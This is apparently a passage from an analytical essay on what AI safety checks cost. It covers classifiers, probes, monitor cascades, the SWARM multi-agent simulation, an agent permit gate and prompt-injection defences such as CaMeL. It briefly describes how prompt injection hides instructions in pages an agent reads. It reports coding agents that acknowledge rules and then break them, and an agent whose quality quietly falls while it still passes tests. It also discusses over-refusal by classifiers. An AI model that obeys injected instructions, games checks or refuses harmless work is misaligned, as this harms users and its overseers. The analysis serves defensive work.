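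Most of the other languages had a higher safety cost than English, and many also gained less protection. Qwen3, one of the four models, had a low safety cost in some languages because its safety training had little effect there. In Chinese, the models were about as safe as in English, but most had a higher safety cost.

Refusals explained only part of this. On two of the three question sets, the normal models refused barely more often than the altered ones, but the judge still found the normal models' answers less helpful, mainly because they had less practical detail and were less comprehensive. An operator who counts only refusals would miss this loss.

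The result depends heavily on the comparison models. Developers rarely publish a version of a model without safety training, so Yoon and colleagues used copies of safety-trained models with the tendency to refuse removed. These copies aren't equivalent to models that never had the training, because the removal may leave other effects of safety training in place and may damage unrelated abilities, perhaps more in some languages than in others. Yoon and colleagues therefore checked whether the altered models did unusually badly on ordinary tasks in any language, and repeated the comparison with models they had put through safety training themselves.

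The safety cost is also a win rate, so two equally good models would score around 50 percent if the judge always had to choose. This measure can rank languages but can't be converted into money or computing power. The questions are also so close to the line between harmful and harmless that the results exaggerate the difference a typical user would notice. Even so, if a marketplace required every household to use the same safety-trained buying agent, the agent would probably serve some households worse than others, and an average loss of quality near zero would not reveal this.

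### Cheaper checks while agents work

Overhead has fallen most for classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers read users' requests and the main model's answers and block harmful ones. In early 2025, the company reported that they added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed to run the model and increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, it reported that a successor adds about 1 percent to the computing power and refuses 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

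Much of the saving comes from probes. A language model produces thousands of internal numbers for every token it processes, and a probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers instead of the text. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 140 billion operations per token, while a simple probe that reads 8,192 numbers performs about 16,000, less than a millionth as many. A second language model would have to process the text itself before it could classify it.

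Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that it had begun using probes with its Gemini models. Pairing a probe with a language model that reviews the harder cases gave the best accuracy for a low cost. However, probes trained on short conversations did poorly on long ones, which is a concern for agents because their records can run to hundreds of pages. Companies have also begun to market the approach. Goodfire, for example, develops tools for reading models' internal numbers. The notes to an interview with its staff on the podcast Latent Space include the same argument that probes are cheaper because nobody has to host a second large model. Goodfire has an interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it.

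Probes and larger classifiers work well together in a cascade. A cheap check reads everything and passes anything suspicious to an expensive one. The total overhead is

c = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ is the overhead of the cheap check, f is the fraction of traffic it passes on, and c₂ is the overhead of the expensive check on the traffic it reads. If the first check costs 0.5 percent and passes on 5 percent of the traffic to a reviewer that costs 50 percent, the total is 0.5 + 0.05 × 50, or 3 percent. Sending everything to the reviewer would cost 50 percent.

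The formula also shows that, in this example, making the first check more accurate would save more than making it cheaper. A free first check would save only half a percentage point, while one that passed on 1 percent of the traffic instead of 5 would cut the total from 3 percent to 1. Nearly everything the first check passes on is harmless, because harmful actions are so rare. Suppose 100 of the million daily actions at the company with 1,000 agents are harmful. The first check passes on 50,000 actions, so at least 49,900 are false alarms, and rechecking them accounts for most of the cascade's cost.

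A cascade can also keep delays short. If the reviewer needs 10 seconds and the agent has to wait, 50,000 reviews take 139 agent-hours a day, about 0.6 percent of the company's total. Reviewing every action this way would take 2,778 agent-hours, or 11.6 percent. These sums are for a monitor that judges each action separately. Watching how a large fleet of agents interacts may cost more.

Engineers have achieved similar reductions elsewhere, for instance in how much patches for processor flaws slow computers down. The optimistic view therefore has strong support as a forecast about computing power. But the savings come from better design, not cheaper computers. If the price of computing halves, the agents and their monitor both become half as expensive to run, so a 20 percent overhead is still 20 percent. The percentage falls only when the monitor uses less computation relative to the agents,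 as a probe or a cascade does.

### What cheaper computing does not fix

False positives are the main weakness of this view, because their cost hardly depends on the price of computing. At the company with 1,000 agents, a cascade with a 3 percent overhead costs $300 a day. If the reviewer correctly clears 98 percent of the harmless actions it receives, it still wrongly flags about 1,000 a day, the same 0.1 percent as before. The company therefore again loses 500 agent-hours and pays $10,000 for human reviews each day. Making the cascade free would save $300 a day. To reduce the cost of human review to $300 a day, the company would have to cut wrongful flags to 30 a day, a rate of 0.003 percent.

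Classifiers have become more accurate as well as cheaper, which is the optimists' best reply. If the refusal rates of Anthropic's two systems applied to each action of an agent, and errors occurred at random, a harmless job of 100 actions would have a 32 percent chance of at least one wrongful refusal with the first system and a 5 percent chance with the second. That is a large improvement, but 5 percent of jobs is still a lot for a company that runs thousands of them. The rates also come from ordinary traffic, most of which is unrelated to forbidden subjects. A team of agents that tests software for security flaws would probably see far more wrongful refusals.

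Accuracy can also get worse from one product to the next, because a developer chooses how cautious to make a classifier. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, with new classifiers for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, Anthropic's guide to using the model for office work, explains that the company tuned these classifiers conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly. They therefore sometimes catch harmless requests, including phrases that merely touch on a related topic. In Leike's terms, Anthropic accepted a higher performance tax in return for a lower time-to-deployment tax. It says it is working to reduce the false positives.

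Anthropic also made each false positive less disruptive. When a request triggers a classifier, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user receives a notice. The work continues, so the user loses only the difference in quality between the two models. That difference may be nothing for an easy request, but it could be considerable for the long and difficult jobs that Anthropic recommends giving to Fable 5.

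The switch lasts for the rest of the chat, however. If each harmless step in a 100-step job has a 0.1 percent chance of triggering a classifier, the weaker model does about 4.9 percent of the work on average, compared with 0.1 percent if each false positive affected only its own step. A user can return to Fable 5 by starting a new chat, but if an agent has been working alone for hours, there may be nobody watching to see the notice.

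## The view that most of the cost buys nothing in ordinary operation

Making a check cheaper is worthwhile only if the check does some good, and some researchers and engineers doubt that most checks do. They think that on an ordinary day a system of agents causes about as much harm with strict rules as without them, so the operator gets little in return for the cost of the rules. They would keep a safety mechanism if its benefit were shown to exceed its running cost.

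The most detailed evidence for this view comes from SWARM, a computer simulation of agents that interact under different rules. In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) report that the agents produced 40 percent less value under strict rules, and the system was no safer. They compare this to the point in economics that regulation can cost more than it is worth.

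### How SWARM measures harm and value

In SWARM, one agent proposes an interaction to another, and some proposals win acceptance. Every interaction is either beneficial or harmful, but nobody can observe which, so the simulation estimates it from four signals. Progress on the task counts for 40 percent. The amount of rework, the number of rejections and misuse warnings, and the other agent's engagement count for 20 percent each. The weighted total, v, lies between −1 and 1, and a formula turns it into p, the probability that the interaction is beneficial:

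p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2v))

For example, if an agent makes good progress (0.8), needs no rework, receives no rejections or warnings and leaves the other agent's engagement unchanged, v is 0.72 and p is 0.81. One round of rework would lower p to 0.71. Aiersilan and Savitt call p a soft label because it keeps the uncertainty that a label of "safe" or "unsafe" would lose.

Toxicity is the average of 1 − p over all accepted interactions. Even a perfect interaction has a p of 0.88, so toxicity can't fall below 0.12. According to SWARM's project page, toxicity above 0.3 indicates serious problems.

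Each interaction also has an expected surplus S for the two agents and an expected harm E to everyone else:

S = p × s⁺ − (1 − p) × s⁻

E = (1 − p) × h

Here s⁺ is the gain from a beneficial interaction, s⁻ is the agents' own loss from a harmful one, and h is its harm to outsiders. In the baseline scenario, s⁺ = 2, s⁻ = 1 and h = 2, so an interaction with p = 0.7 has a surplus of 1.1 and an expected harm of 0.6.

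The two agents' payoffs are:

initiator's payoff = θS − τ − c_a − ρ_a E + w r_a

partner's payoff = (1 − θ)S + τ − c_b − ρ_b E + w r_b

The share θ is one half in every scenario, so the agents split the surplus equally. The safety mechanisms enter through c, which covers taxes and penalties, and through ρ, the share of the outside harm that each agent must pay for. The last term is a bonus for a good reputation. Welfare is in effect the sum of the agents' payoffs, so the payment τ, which passes from one agent to the other, cancels out.

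### What strict rules cost in the simulation

Aiersilan and Savitt simulated seven scenarios with different mixes of agents and rules. They ran each scenario five times with different random seeds, and each run lasted 20 rounds of 15 steps. The baseline had no safety mechanisms. The strict scenario had a 10 percent transaction tax, audits of 25 percent of interactions, reputations that faded quickly, and a freeze for any agent whose recent toxicity exceeded 0.35. Toxicity was 0.300 in both scenarios, but welfare was 181.38 in the baseline and 108.50 under the strict rules.

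The two scenarios behind the paper's headline result differ in more than their rules. The baseline had three honest agents, one opportunistic agent and one deceptive agent. The strict scenario added a second opportunist and an adversarial agent, which tries to cause as much harm as it can. The payoffs also differed, so at a toxicity of 0.300, an average interaction was worth 1.10 units to the agents in the baseline and 1.30 in the strict scenario, before taxes and penalties. Equal toxicity in a worse population could mean that the rules worked, and the welfare figures are not on the same scale.

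A second set of experiments gives a fairer comparison. Aiersilan and Savitt started from the strict scenario and changed one mechanism at a time, keeping the agents and payoffs the same.

| Mechanism | Setting | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax | 0% | 0.294 | 136.15 |
| | 5% | 0.297 | 121.05 |
| | 10% (strict scenario) | 0.300 | 108.50 |
| | 15% | 0.304 | 98.74 |
| | 20% | 0.307 | 90.79 |
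| | 30% | 0.313 | 72.40 |
| Freeze threshold | 0.20 | 0.335 | 38.21 |
| | 0.35 (strict scenario) | 0.300 | 108.50 |
| | 0.50 | 0.333 | 143.88 |
| | 0.65 | 0.327 | 146.99 |
| | 0.80 | 0.327 | 146.99 |
| Share of interactions audited | 0% | 0.299 | 111.89 |
| | 5% | 0.299 | 111.63 |
| | 10% | 0.300 | 109.31 |
| | 25% (strict scenario) | 0.300 | 108.50 |
| | 50% | 0.300 | 106.74 |

The strongest evidence for this view is the result for the tax. A 10 percent rate lowered welfare by 20 percent, and toxicity rose slightly instead of falling. Letting the agents' reputations fade didn't help either, since welfare was highest and toxicity lowest when reputations didn't fade at all.

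The freeze did reduce harm. Tightening the threshold from 0.80 to 0.35 lowered welfare by 26 percent, but it also lowered toxicity from 0.327 to 0.300. That drop is 13 percent of the largest reduction the formula allows, and several times larger than chance variation between the runs would suggest.

But a freeze can easily be too strict. At a threshold of 0.20, welfare collapsed and toxicity was higher than with hardly any freezing. An honest agent that makes good progress without rework has a toxicity of about 0.19, and the average for honest agents is 0.26, according to an appendix to the paper. A threshold of 0.20 therefore probably freezes many of the agents that the rule is supposed to protect. Thresholds of 0.65 and 0.80 gave identical results, which suggests that no agent's recent toxicity ever fell between the two.

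### Where the lost welfare goes

Aiersilan and Savitt tested charging agents for the harm they do to outsiders. When they raised the share of harm charged (ρ) from 0 to 1, welfare fell from 262 to −67 while toxicity stayed at 0.315. They conclude that full charging makes the system unsustainable at this level of harm.

The numbers fall almost linearly, by about 33 for each 0.1 added to ρ. Subtracting the charge from the agents' payoffs would produce this pattern if they behaved the same way at every level of ρ. The charge lowers their payoffs and changes nothing else in the simulation.

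The line also shows how much harm there was. According to the payoff equations, both agents pay the charge, so at a ρ of 1 they pay for the harm twice. Total charges at that level come to about 330, which puts the harm itself at 165. With no charge, the outsiders still suffer those 165 units, but the welfare figure leaves them out. A full account would count the harm once and treat the charges as money that somebody else receives:

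full account = reported welfare + charges paid − harm to outsiders

| Charge (ρ) | Reported welfare | Charges paid | Harm to outsiders | Full account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 262 | 0 | 165 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 229 | 33 | 165 | 97 |
| 0.3 | 163 | 99 | 165 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 97 | 165 | 165 | 97 |
| 0.7 | 31 | 231 | 165 | 97 |
| 1.0 | −68 | 330 | 165 | 97 |

On this account, the charge neither costs nor benefits society. The reported welfare is correct only when ρ is 0.5, where two half-charges add up to the whole harm.

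SWARM's developers have met the same problem elsewhere. They report on the project page that populations with only 20 percent honest agents had 55 percent higher welfare than entirely honest ones. They call this a "measurement artifact" of how the simulation accounts for harm, one that disappears once ρ reaches 0.5.

The transaction tax has a similar problem. The equations subtract it from the agents' payoffs without adding it to anyone else's, so the simulation counts the revenue as destroyed. The externality results fit this reading closely. A harm of 165 units at a toxicity of 0.315 implies about 262 accepted interactions, which would give the agents a surplus of 276. Every scenario with these payoffs except the baseline had a 5 percent tax, and subtracting 5 percent from 276 leaves 262, the welfare that Aiersilan and Savitt report when ρ is 0.

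Leaving out the revenue is legitimate if the model's author makes it clear. For example, according to the documentation for BAM Engine, another economic simulator, the tax in its *Taxation Extension* removes revenue from the economy without redistributing it, to push more firms into bankruptcy. But the omission matters a great deal when the question is what a tax costs.

The tax revenue is not part of the deadweight loss. In the earlier example, a one-cent tax deterred 50,000 queries a day, for a deadweight loss of $250. If the agents still make 950,000 queries a day, the tax also raises $9,500. Counting this revenue as a loss would put the total at $9,750, which is 39 times the actual deadweight loss.

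The deadweight loss also grows faster than the tax. If doubling the tax to two cents deterred twice as many queries, and their average value rose from half a cent to one cent, the loss would quadruple to $1,000 a day. This is one reason to keep such taxes very small.

A tax can even create value if the activity it deters harms other people. If each of the 50,000 deterred queries would have cost others one cent by slowing their agents' searches, the total harm would have been $500 a day. The queries would have earned their owners only $250, so the tax would leave society $250 a day better off. Tomašev and colleagues propose a fee on redundant data for this purpose, but SWARM taxes good and bad interactions at the same rate.

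Much of the loss in the strict scenario is probably tax revenue, although Aiersilan and Savitt call the tax "a pure deadweight loss." SWARM's project page describes the tax as a percentage of payoffs. On that basis, agents left with 108.50 after a 10 percent tax received about 121 before it. Revenue would then account for 12 of the 28 units that disappeared, and the real loss would be 11 percent of welfare rather than 20. In a separate experiment mentioned in the paper, a 15 percent tax reduced welfare from 165.1 to 140.0. Fifteen percent of 165.1 is 24.8, so revenue alone would explain nearly all of the 25.1 drop.

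### The same results with harm and revenue included

A rough recalculation can apply both corrections to the strict scenario, where a harmful interaction does 3 units of damage to outsiders. It adds the tax revenue back to the total and subtracts the harm that the accepted interactions would have caused. It leaves out reputation bonuses and audit penalties, which the paper doesn't list separately.

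| Tax | Freeze threshold | Reported welfare | With revenue returned | Harm to outsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 136 | 136 | 90 | 46 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 109 | 121 | 83 | 37 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 147 | 163 | 134 | 29 |

The tax still causes a net loss, because agents lose more from the interactions it prevents than outsiders gain from the reduction in harm, so this part of the argument holds. According to SWARM's documentation, transaction taxes reduce exploitation but also reduce welfare. These results show only the welfare loss.

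By the reported figures, the strict freeze threshold reduces welfare by 38 units, but it comes out 8 units ahead once the harm is included. This lead is small compared with the variation between runs, and a lower estimate of the harm would reverse it, so it doesn't prove that the strict freeze is better. Still, the simulation gives no good reason to call the freeze a waste. The best policy in these results is the strict freeze without the tax.

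SWARM also leaves out some costs that an operator would have to pay. It penalizes agents when an audit finds a violation, but it includes no cost for the audits themselves or for the computing power a real monitor would need to score every interaction. The small fall in welfare from more audits is therefore not an estimate of what auditing costs.

### Agents that cannot respond

Most of the agents in these experiments follow fixed scripts. Aiersilan and Savitt list as a limitation that these agents treat taxes, freezes and audits as entries in an account and don't change their plans in response. A freeze can still reduce harm because it temporarily removes the worst agents from the market. Taxes, audits and charges for harm work mainly by giving agents a reason to behave differently, which scripted agents can't act on.

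The problem is clearest in the audit results. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that deterrence may have reached its limit at low audit rates, or that the penalties were too weak. The first explanation doesn't fit because toxicity was the same with no audits. Stronger penalties might not have helped either, if the agents had no way to take them into account. The experiment therefore can't test whether audits deter bad behaviour, a question that has its own theory and evidence from real markets.

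One of the paper's companion experiments combined the charge for harm with adaptive acceptance, in which the standard an interaction has to meet can change as the simulation runs. At a ρ of 1, this reduced toxicity by 34 percent and raised welfare by 137 percent compared with a fixed standard. When the agents could also learn to improve their work after a rejection, welfare was higher than with fixed behaviour at every level of the charge. Aiersilan and Savitt therefore attribute the fall from 262 to −67 to the scripted agents, not to the charge itself. They recommend graduated charges with adaptive acceptance over rigid thresholds, which supports designing the rules better more than it supports having fewer of them.

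The 137 percent figure probably overstates the welfare gain. If the experiment used the baseline payoffs and subtracted the harm from both agents' payoffs, it counted the harm twice, and rejecting any interaction with a toxicity above 0.29 would raise reported welfare. When the harm is counted once, interactions are worth having up to a toxicity of 0.40. Some of the reported gain may have come from rejecting interactions that did more good than harm. The fall in toxicity doesn't depend on how the harm is counted.

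Agents built on language models may respond to rules more than scripted agents do. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates an online marketplace with such agents and finds that outside enforcement changed their strategic reasoning as well as what they could do. Enforcement kept welfare higher and steadier, even when financial pressure gave the agents strong reasons to deceive. This result is the opposite of the SWARM pattern, though it also comes only from a simulation.

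Aiersilan and Savitt connected SWARM to several language models. In one test, agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, made eight times as many proposals as scripted agents and earned almost the same payoffs. The test shows that the scoring works on real models' output, but not how those models would react to a higher tax or more audits. Limited budgets also kept the tests small.

The scores are uncertain. Nobody has checked the soft labels against human judgements of which interactions were harmful, and Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that real use would require this. In a test with Anthropic's Claude models, agents instructed to be safe scored slightly worse on toxicity because the scoring program scored their cautious language as a lack of cooperation. The appendix also reports an average p of 0.098 for adversarial agents, although the formula can't produce a value below 0.119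 at the setting the paper uses. Comparisons between two settings of the same simulation can still be valid despite such errors, but a toxicity score of 0.300 means little outside that simulation.

### What an average leaves out

Average toxicity can stay near the baseline even when the system breaks down completely. In one of the seven scenarios, half the agents were adversarial, and all interactions stopped after an early period of exploitation. Toxicity was only 0.308, barely above the baseline, because the average covers only interactions that took place. Welfare was 110.12, slightly higher than in the strict scenario.

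A single disastrous interaction would be even harder to detect. If one interaction in 10,000 had the worst possible score, 0.88 instead of 0.30, average toxicity would rise by less than 0.0001. The simulation also fixes the harm from each harmful interaction at 2 to 3 units, so none can do much more damage than another. These results therefore can't test the view that safety mechanisms are worthwhile mainly because they prevent rare disasters, since SWARM contains no such disasters.

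Slow declines are easier to detect. In another companion experiment, an agent cut its costs by 98 percent over 20 rounds while the quality of its work fell. It still passed simple pass-or-fail tests, but SWARM's continuous measures all showed the decline. Monitoring can therefore be useful in ordinary operation, at least when it measures quality on a continuous scale.

### A check that caught nothing new

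Evidence from working systems is scarcer, and most of it comes from individual engineers. In *The Tax on the Happy Path*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes removing a safety check from Zabriskie, a software project he builds with AI coding agents. He had added the check because his agents would read a rule, acknowledge it and then break it.

Before an agent could merge a change into the main version of the code, it had to file a permit. The permit listed the files the change could touch, how risky it was, and the tests that would show that it worked. For riskier changes, the agent also had to run those tests and file the results as proof. An automated gate blocked any change that lacked a valid permit or exceeded its permit.

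The proof was valid only for one exact state of the code. Whenever an agent brought its change up to date with the main version, it had to run the tests again, and the project's ordinary checks then ran the same tests a second time. In a busy week, this could happen five or six times to a single change. The browser tests alone took several minutes. The gate therefore used more tokens, waiting time and money as the project moved faster.

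In April 2026, Meiklejohn looked at the last 100 runs of the project's automated checks, about a week of work. The gate had blocked four changes, all for test failures that the ordinary checks had also caught. It had never blocked a change for touching files outside its permit or for understating its risk, so he switched it off.

He proposes judging any such gate by whether it catches failures that other checks would miss, and whether complying with it costs less over the life of the project than the failures it prevents. He still believes that agents should declare what they intend to change, but thinks his design was wrong to check those declarations at the most expensive point.

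The record is good evidence that the repeated tests added little. The gate ran the same commands as the ordinary checks, so it was very unlikely to find failures that they would miss, and a longer record would probably show the same.

The record is much less informative about the limits on which files a change could touch, because Meiklejohn mentions no other check that enforced them. If the gate stopped one such violation in every 100 runs on average, it would still have a 37 percent chance of stopping none in a given 100. Meiklejohn warns that the sample is small. Whether stopping one violation in 100 runs would justify the cost depends on the damage it would do, which a record with no violations can't show.

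A count of zero could also mean that the gate was working. The agents may have stayed within their permits because they had to declare them and a violation would block the change. To find out, Meiklejohn would have to compare the agents' behaviour with and without the gate. But without permits, no agent declares in advance which files it will touch, so violations would be harder to count.

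## The view from security engineering: a budget and a named threat

Computer security engineers also have to judge checks that may go a long time without stopping anything, because most of the machines they protect are not under attack on any given day. They usually start by naming the attack a defence has to stop, then test the defence against that attack and set a limit on how much it may slow the machine. On this view, a defence can be worth 5 percent of running costs even in a year without attacks, but even a strong defence is useless if it is so slow that nobody switches it on.

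### The adoption threshold

The best-known limit on overhead comes from work on memory errors. A program written in C or C++ can write past the end of a block of memory, or keep using a block after releasing it, and attackers exploit such errors to take control of the program. In *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (2013), Szekeres, Payer and colleagues asked why most defences proposed over 30 years had never come into use. They found that defences with an overhead above roughly 10 percent tended not to be widely adopted. Some people in the industry put the limit at 5 percent.

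| Defence | Average overhead | Highest overhead | In use by 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory safety (SoftBound with CETS) | 116% | 300% | No |
| Bounds checks on every pointer (SoftBound) | 67% | 150% | No |
| Limits on where each pointer may write (WIT) | 10% | 25% | No |
| Separate copy of return addresses (shadow stack) | 5% | 12% | No |
| Secret value next to each return address (stack cookies) | 0% | 5% | Yes |
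| Random memory layout for libraries (ASLR) | 0% | 0% | Yes |

These figures are rough. Most come from the defences' own developers, who used different machines and test programs. Like many security researchers, they may also have measured the overhead badly.

Low overhead was not enough. WIT and shadow stacks were within the 10 percent limit, but WIT raised false alarms when a program used unmodified libraries, and shadow stacks needed special handling for some ordinary program behaviour. Szekeres and colleagues regard false alarms in normal operation as unacceptable, a standard that no agent monitor described so far could meet.

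The threshold also describes how much slowdown people accept, which may differ from how much is justified. *Memory Safe C/C++*, a blog post that discusses the survey, lists several possible reasons why the stronger defences stayed unused. One is that the slowdown really does more harm than the vulnerabilities. Another is that people only act as if it did, because they experience the slowdown immediately and the harm from vulnerabilities later. Adoption figures fit both explanations. They also show that a strict limit can favour weak defences. Stack cookies were among the most widely used protections and, according to Szekeres and colleagues, belonged to the weakest group.

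### Patches for processor flaws

Operating system developers have accepted overheads far above 10 percent when the threat seemed serious enough. In late 2017, researchers discovered that processors from all major manufacturers could leak private data through a feature that makes them faster. The processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results but leaves traces that another program can use to infer the data. Many of the patches make the processor do extra work whenever it crosses a security boundary, for example when an application calls the operating system.

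In *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, Behrens (2022) measured how much patches against these attacks slowed eight Intel and AMD processors released between 2014 and 2021. He ran each test with the standard patches, then switched them off one after another, repeating the runs until the margin of error was small.

| Work | Slowdown from the patches |
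|---|---|
| Constant calls to the operating system | Over 30% on older Intel processors, under 3% on the newest |
| JavaScript in the Firefox browser | 15–25%, with no clear fall over time |
| Heavy computation within one program | Usually within 0.5%, too small to distinguish from zero |

The slowdown depended largely on how often the workload triggered a protective step, just as the delay from checking an agent's tool calls depends on how often it makes them.

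New hardware reduced the first slowdown mainly because the newest processors no longer needed the slowest patches. The patches had not become much faster. The browser slowdown did not shrink in the same way because it came from flaws that even the newest processors still had. Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, is more pessimistic about the whole effort. She writes that researchers kept proposing faster and more thorough protections, but the older, slower ones remained the most popular.

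The default settings in Linux show how engineers apply a budget. One of the flaws, Speculative Store Bypass, is difficult to exploit, and the only available fix slows programs down severely. Linux therefore applies the fix only to programs that ask for it. Until January 2022, it also applied the fix automatically to a group of programs that included Firefox. Linux also lets one processor core run two tasks at once by default, although switching this feature off would close another leak on some processors. In both cases, the developers knew about the attack and how much performance they would lose by stopping it, and they accepted some risk.

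### A cheap check on every operation

The overhead of bounds checking later became much smaller. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes how the company switched on a hardened version of the standard C++ library across its servers. Whenever a program reads or writes an item in a standard list, for example, the library checks that the item exists. The average overhead was 0.30 percent.

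SoftBound checks every pointer, while the hardened library covers only standard data structures, so part of the library's saving over SoftBound's 67 percent overhead comes from checking less. The rest comes from efficient design and from compilers that remove redundant checks. Google's engineers also cut the overhead from 0.35 to 0.30 percent by removing one unnecessary check. They exempted a few pieces of speed-critical code after reviewing each one.

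The checks uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, and Google expects them to prevent 1,000 to 2,000 new ones a year. Fixing the bugs reduced one common type of crash by 30 percent across its servers, which is useful in ordinary operation even if no attacker ever appears. The hardened library also disrupted an exercise in which Google's own staff played the attackers.

The 0.30 percent doesn't include the work of setting up the library. Google ran it in tests for over a year and fixed hundreds of bugs before extending it to live services over several months. This slow introduction was needed because a faulty defence can crash the machines it protects, as a CrowdStrike update did in 2024. At Google's scale, even the small overhead takes substantial computing power.

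### A costly check on a small sample

If a check is too slow to run everywhere, engineers can run it on a random sample. Electric Fence, a debugging tool from 1987, surrounded each block of memory with forbidden zones, so that a program crashed as soon as it accessed memory outside the block. It could increase memory use a hundredfold and slow programs by a similar factor. *GWP-ASan* (Serebryany, Denton and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of tools that apply the same method to very few blocks. Meta's version samples one block in 1,000 by default, and on Android the tool is active in one of every 128 program launches.

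Google could detect no slowdown on its servers, and its developers fixed more than 550 bugs found this way in 2023. In the Chrome browser, the tool led to 271 bug reports, 176 of them about bugs that attackers could possibly have exploited. People still had to screen the alerts before filing them, because some made no sense.

Sampling works here because the same bug exists on millions of machines. At a sampling rate of one in 1,000, a bug that occurs once has a 0.1 percent chance of being detected, but one that occurs 5,000 times has a 99.3 percent chance of being detected at least once. After a single detection, developers can fix the bug everywhere. Rare bugs mostly escape detection. About half of the detected bugs turned up only once, and Serebryany and colleagues suspect that many more have never turned up. They stress that the tool does not protect against attacks, because it would almost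 certainly miss any particular attack.

An operator of agents could audit in the same way. Take the company whose 1,000 agents perform a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful. A reviewer with 50 percent overhead would cost $5,000 a day if it read everything and $5 if it read one action in 1,000. At the lower rate, even a reviewer that recognised every harmful action it read would find only one every ten days on average, after about 1,000 harmful actions had taken place. That single finding could be enough to stop the rest if one badly written instruction caused them all, but the audit would help very little if each had a different cause or if one of them was a disaster.

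Android also shows how to make alerts less disruptive. Since version 14, the tool by default reports an error in an app and lets the app continue, because a crash would annoy the user. A monitor for agents could likewise raise an alert without triggering a freeze, but the action would then go ahead.

### Prompt injection and the cost of CaMeL

Among threats to agents, prompt injection is the closest equivalent to a memory error, since it also gives engineers a specific attack to test against. An attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will follow them. Most defences add to the running cost. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 41 works on the subject and found that 33 of the defences need extra computing power.

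CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is one of the strictest defenses against prompt injection. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), it divides the work between two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts the values the plan needs, such as a price from a web page. Because the first model never reads that material, instructions hidden in it can corrupt a value but can't rewrite the plan. The software that runs the plan labels each value with its source and with who may see it, and enforces rules based on those labels.

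An early test, in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. Four papers from 2026 report a much wider range. *AttriGuard* tested two models under attack, *ActGuard* used a different set of tasks, AgentDyn, *CapLite* used small models, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen.

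| Source | CaMeL's token use or cost, relative to no defence | Time, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| *Indirect Prompt Injections* | 2.8× input, 2.7× output | – |
| *AttriGuard*, Gemini | 10.6× input, 28× output | 14× |
| *AttriGuard*, Llama | 3.9× input, 6.9× output | 7.4× |
| *ActGuard* | 2.0× cost | 4.0× |
| *CapLite* | 3.3× tokens | – |
| *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* | 1.6× input, 35× output | – |

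As with the processor patches, the overhead depends on the task. Output rose 35-fold for the computer-using agents because the plan has to cover every situation the agent might encounter on the screen, whereas an undefended agent looks at the screen and decides what to do next.

Lost work may be the larger drawback. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 30 percent of its tasks when not under attack. On AgentDyn, the agent with CaMeL scored 0 for useful work, compared with 35 for the undefended agent. An agent can't easily adapt a plan written in advance to what it finds. Other defences often have the same weakness. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, the defences in 34 of the 41 works can't handle tasks in which the user asks the agent to act on instructions in a document.

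Most of these measurements come from developers of rival defences, who have an interest in making CaMeL look expensive and may not have tuned it well. But CaMeL's designers also found high token use in their own tests. *Kairos* (2026) quotes them as reporting about 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens.

Some defences use fewer tokens but may let more attacks through. The figures in *CapLite* are enough to calculate how many tokens each defence uses per completed task, including those used on failures.

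| Defence | Tokens per task attempted | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapLite | 17,100 | 29.0% | 59,000 | 0 |
| CaMeL | 93,700 | about 29% | 323,000 | 20 |
| DRIFT | 28,100 | 34.9% | 81,000 | 214 |
| IPIGuard | 60,500 | 35.7% | 169,000 | 435 |
| Progent | 63,400 | 40.6% | 156,000 | 676 |

CapLite uses even fewer tokens per attempt than an undefended agent, which needs 28,000. That doesn't necessarily make it more efficient, because a defence can also reduce token use by giving up on tasks early, as *ActGuard* points out. Low token use doesn't guarantee speed either. DRIFT used hardly more tokens than an undefended agent in this test, but took 7.3 times as long in *Think Twice Before You Act*.

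Few of these defences come near the 10 percent limit. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes one that roughly doubles both token use and time under attack. The defence in *Kairos* comes closer because fixed rules decide most cases and a language model handles only the rest. It uses 17.7 percent more tokens when there is no attack.

But a 10 percent limit may be too strict for agents. Suppose a job uses $1 of computing power and is worth $20 when finished. CaMeL's 2.8-fold token use would add about $1.80 per job, which is as much as the operator would lose if the share of jobs completed fell by nine percentage points. For valuable work, the tasks a defence stops agents from completing therefore matter more than the extra tokens it uses. These figures are for single agents, and the cost may grow differently in a team.

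### How much to spend

The adoption threshold doesn't depend on how much harm a defence prevents. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, proposed a model that does take this into account. A firm faces one threat, which occurs with probability t and succeeds with probability v if the firm does nothing more to protect itself. A successful attack costs λ. Writing L for t × λ, the expected loss is vL. If the firm spends z on security, the chance that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z, v), and the net benefit is:

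net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

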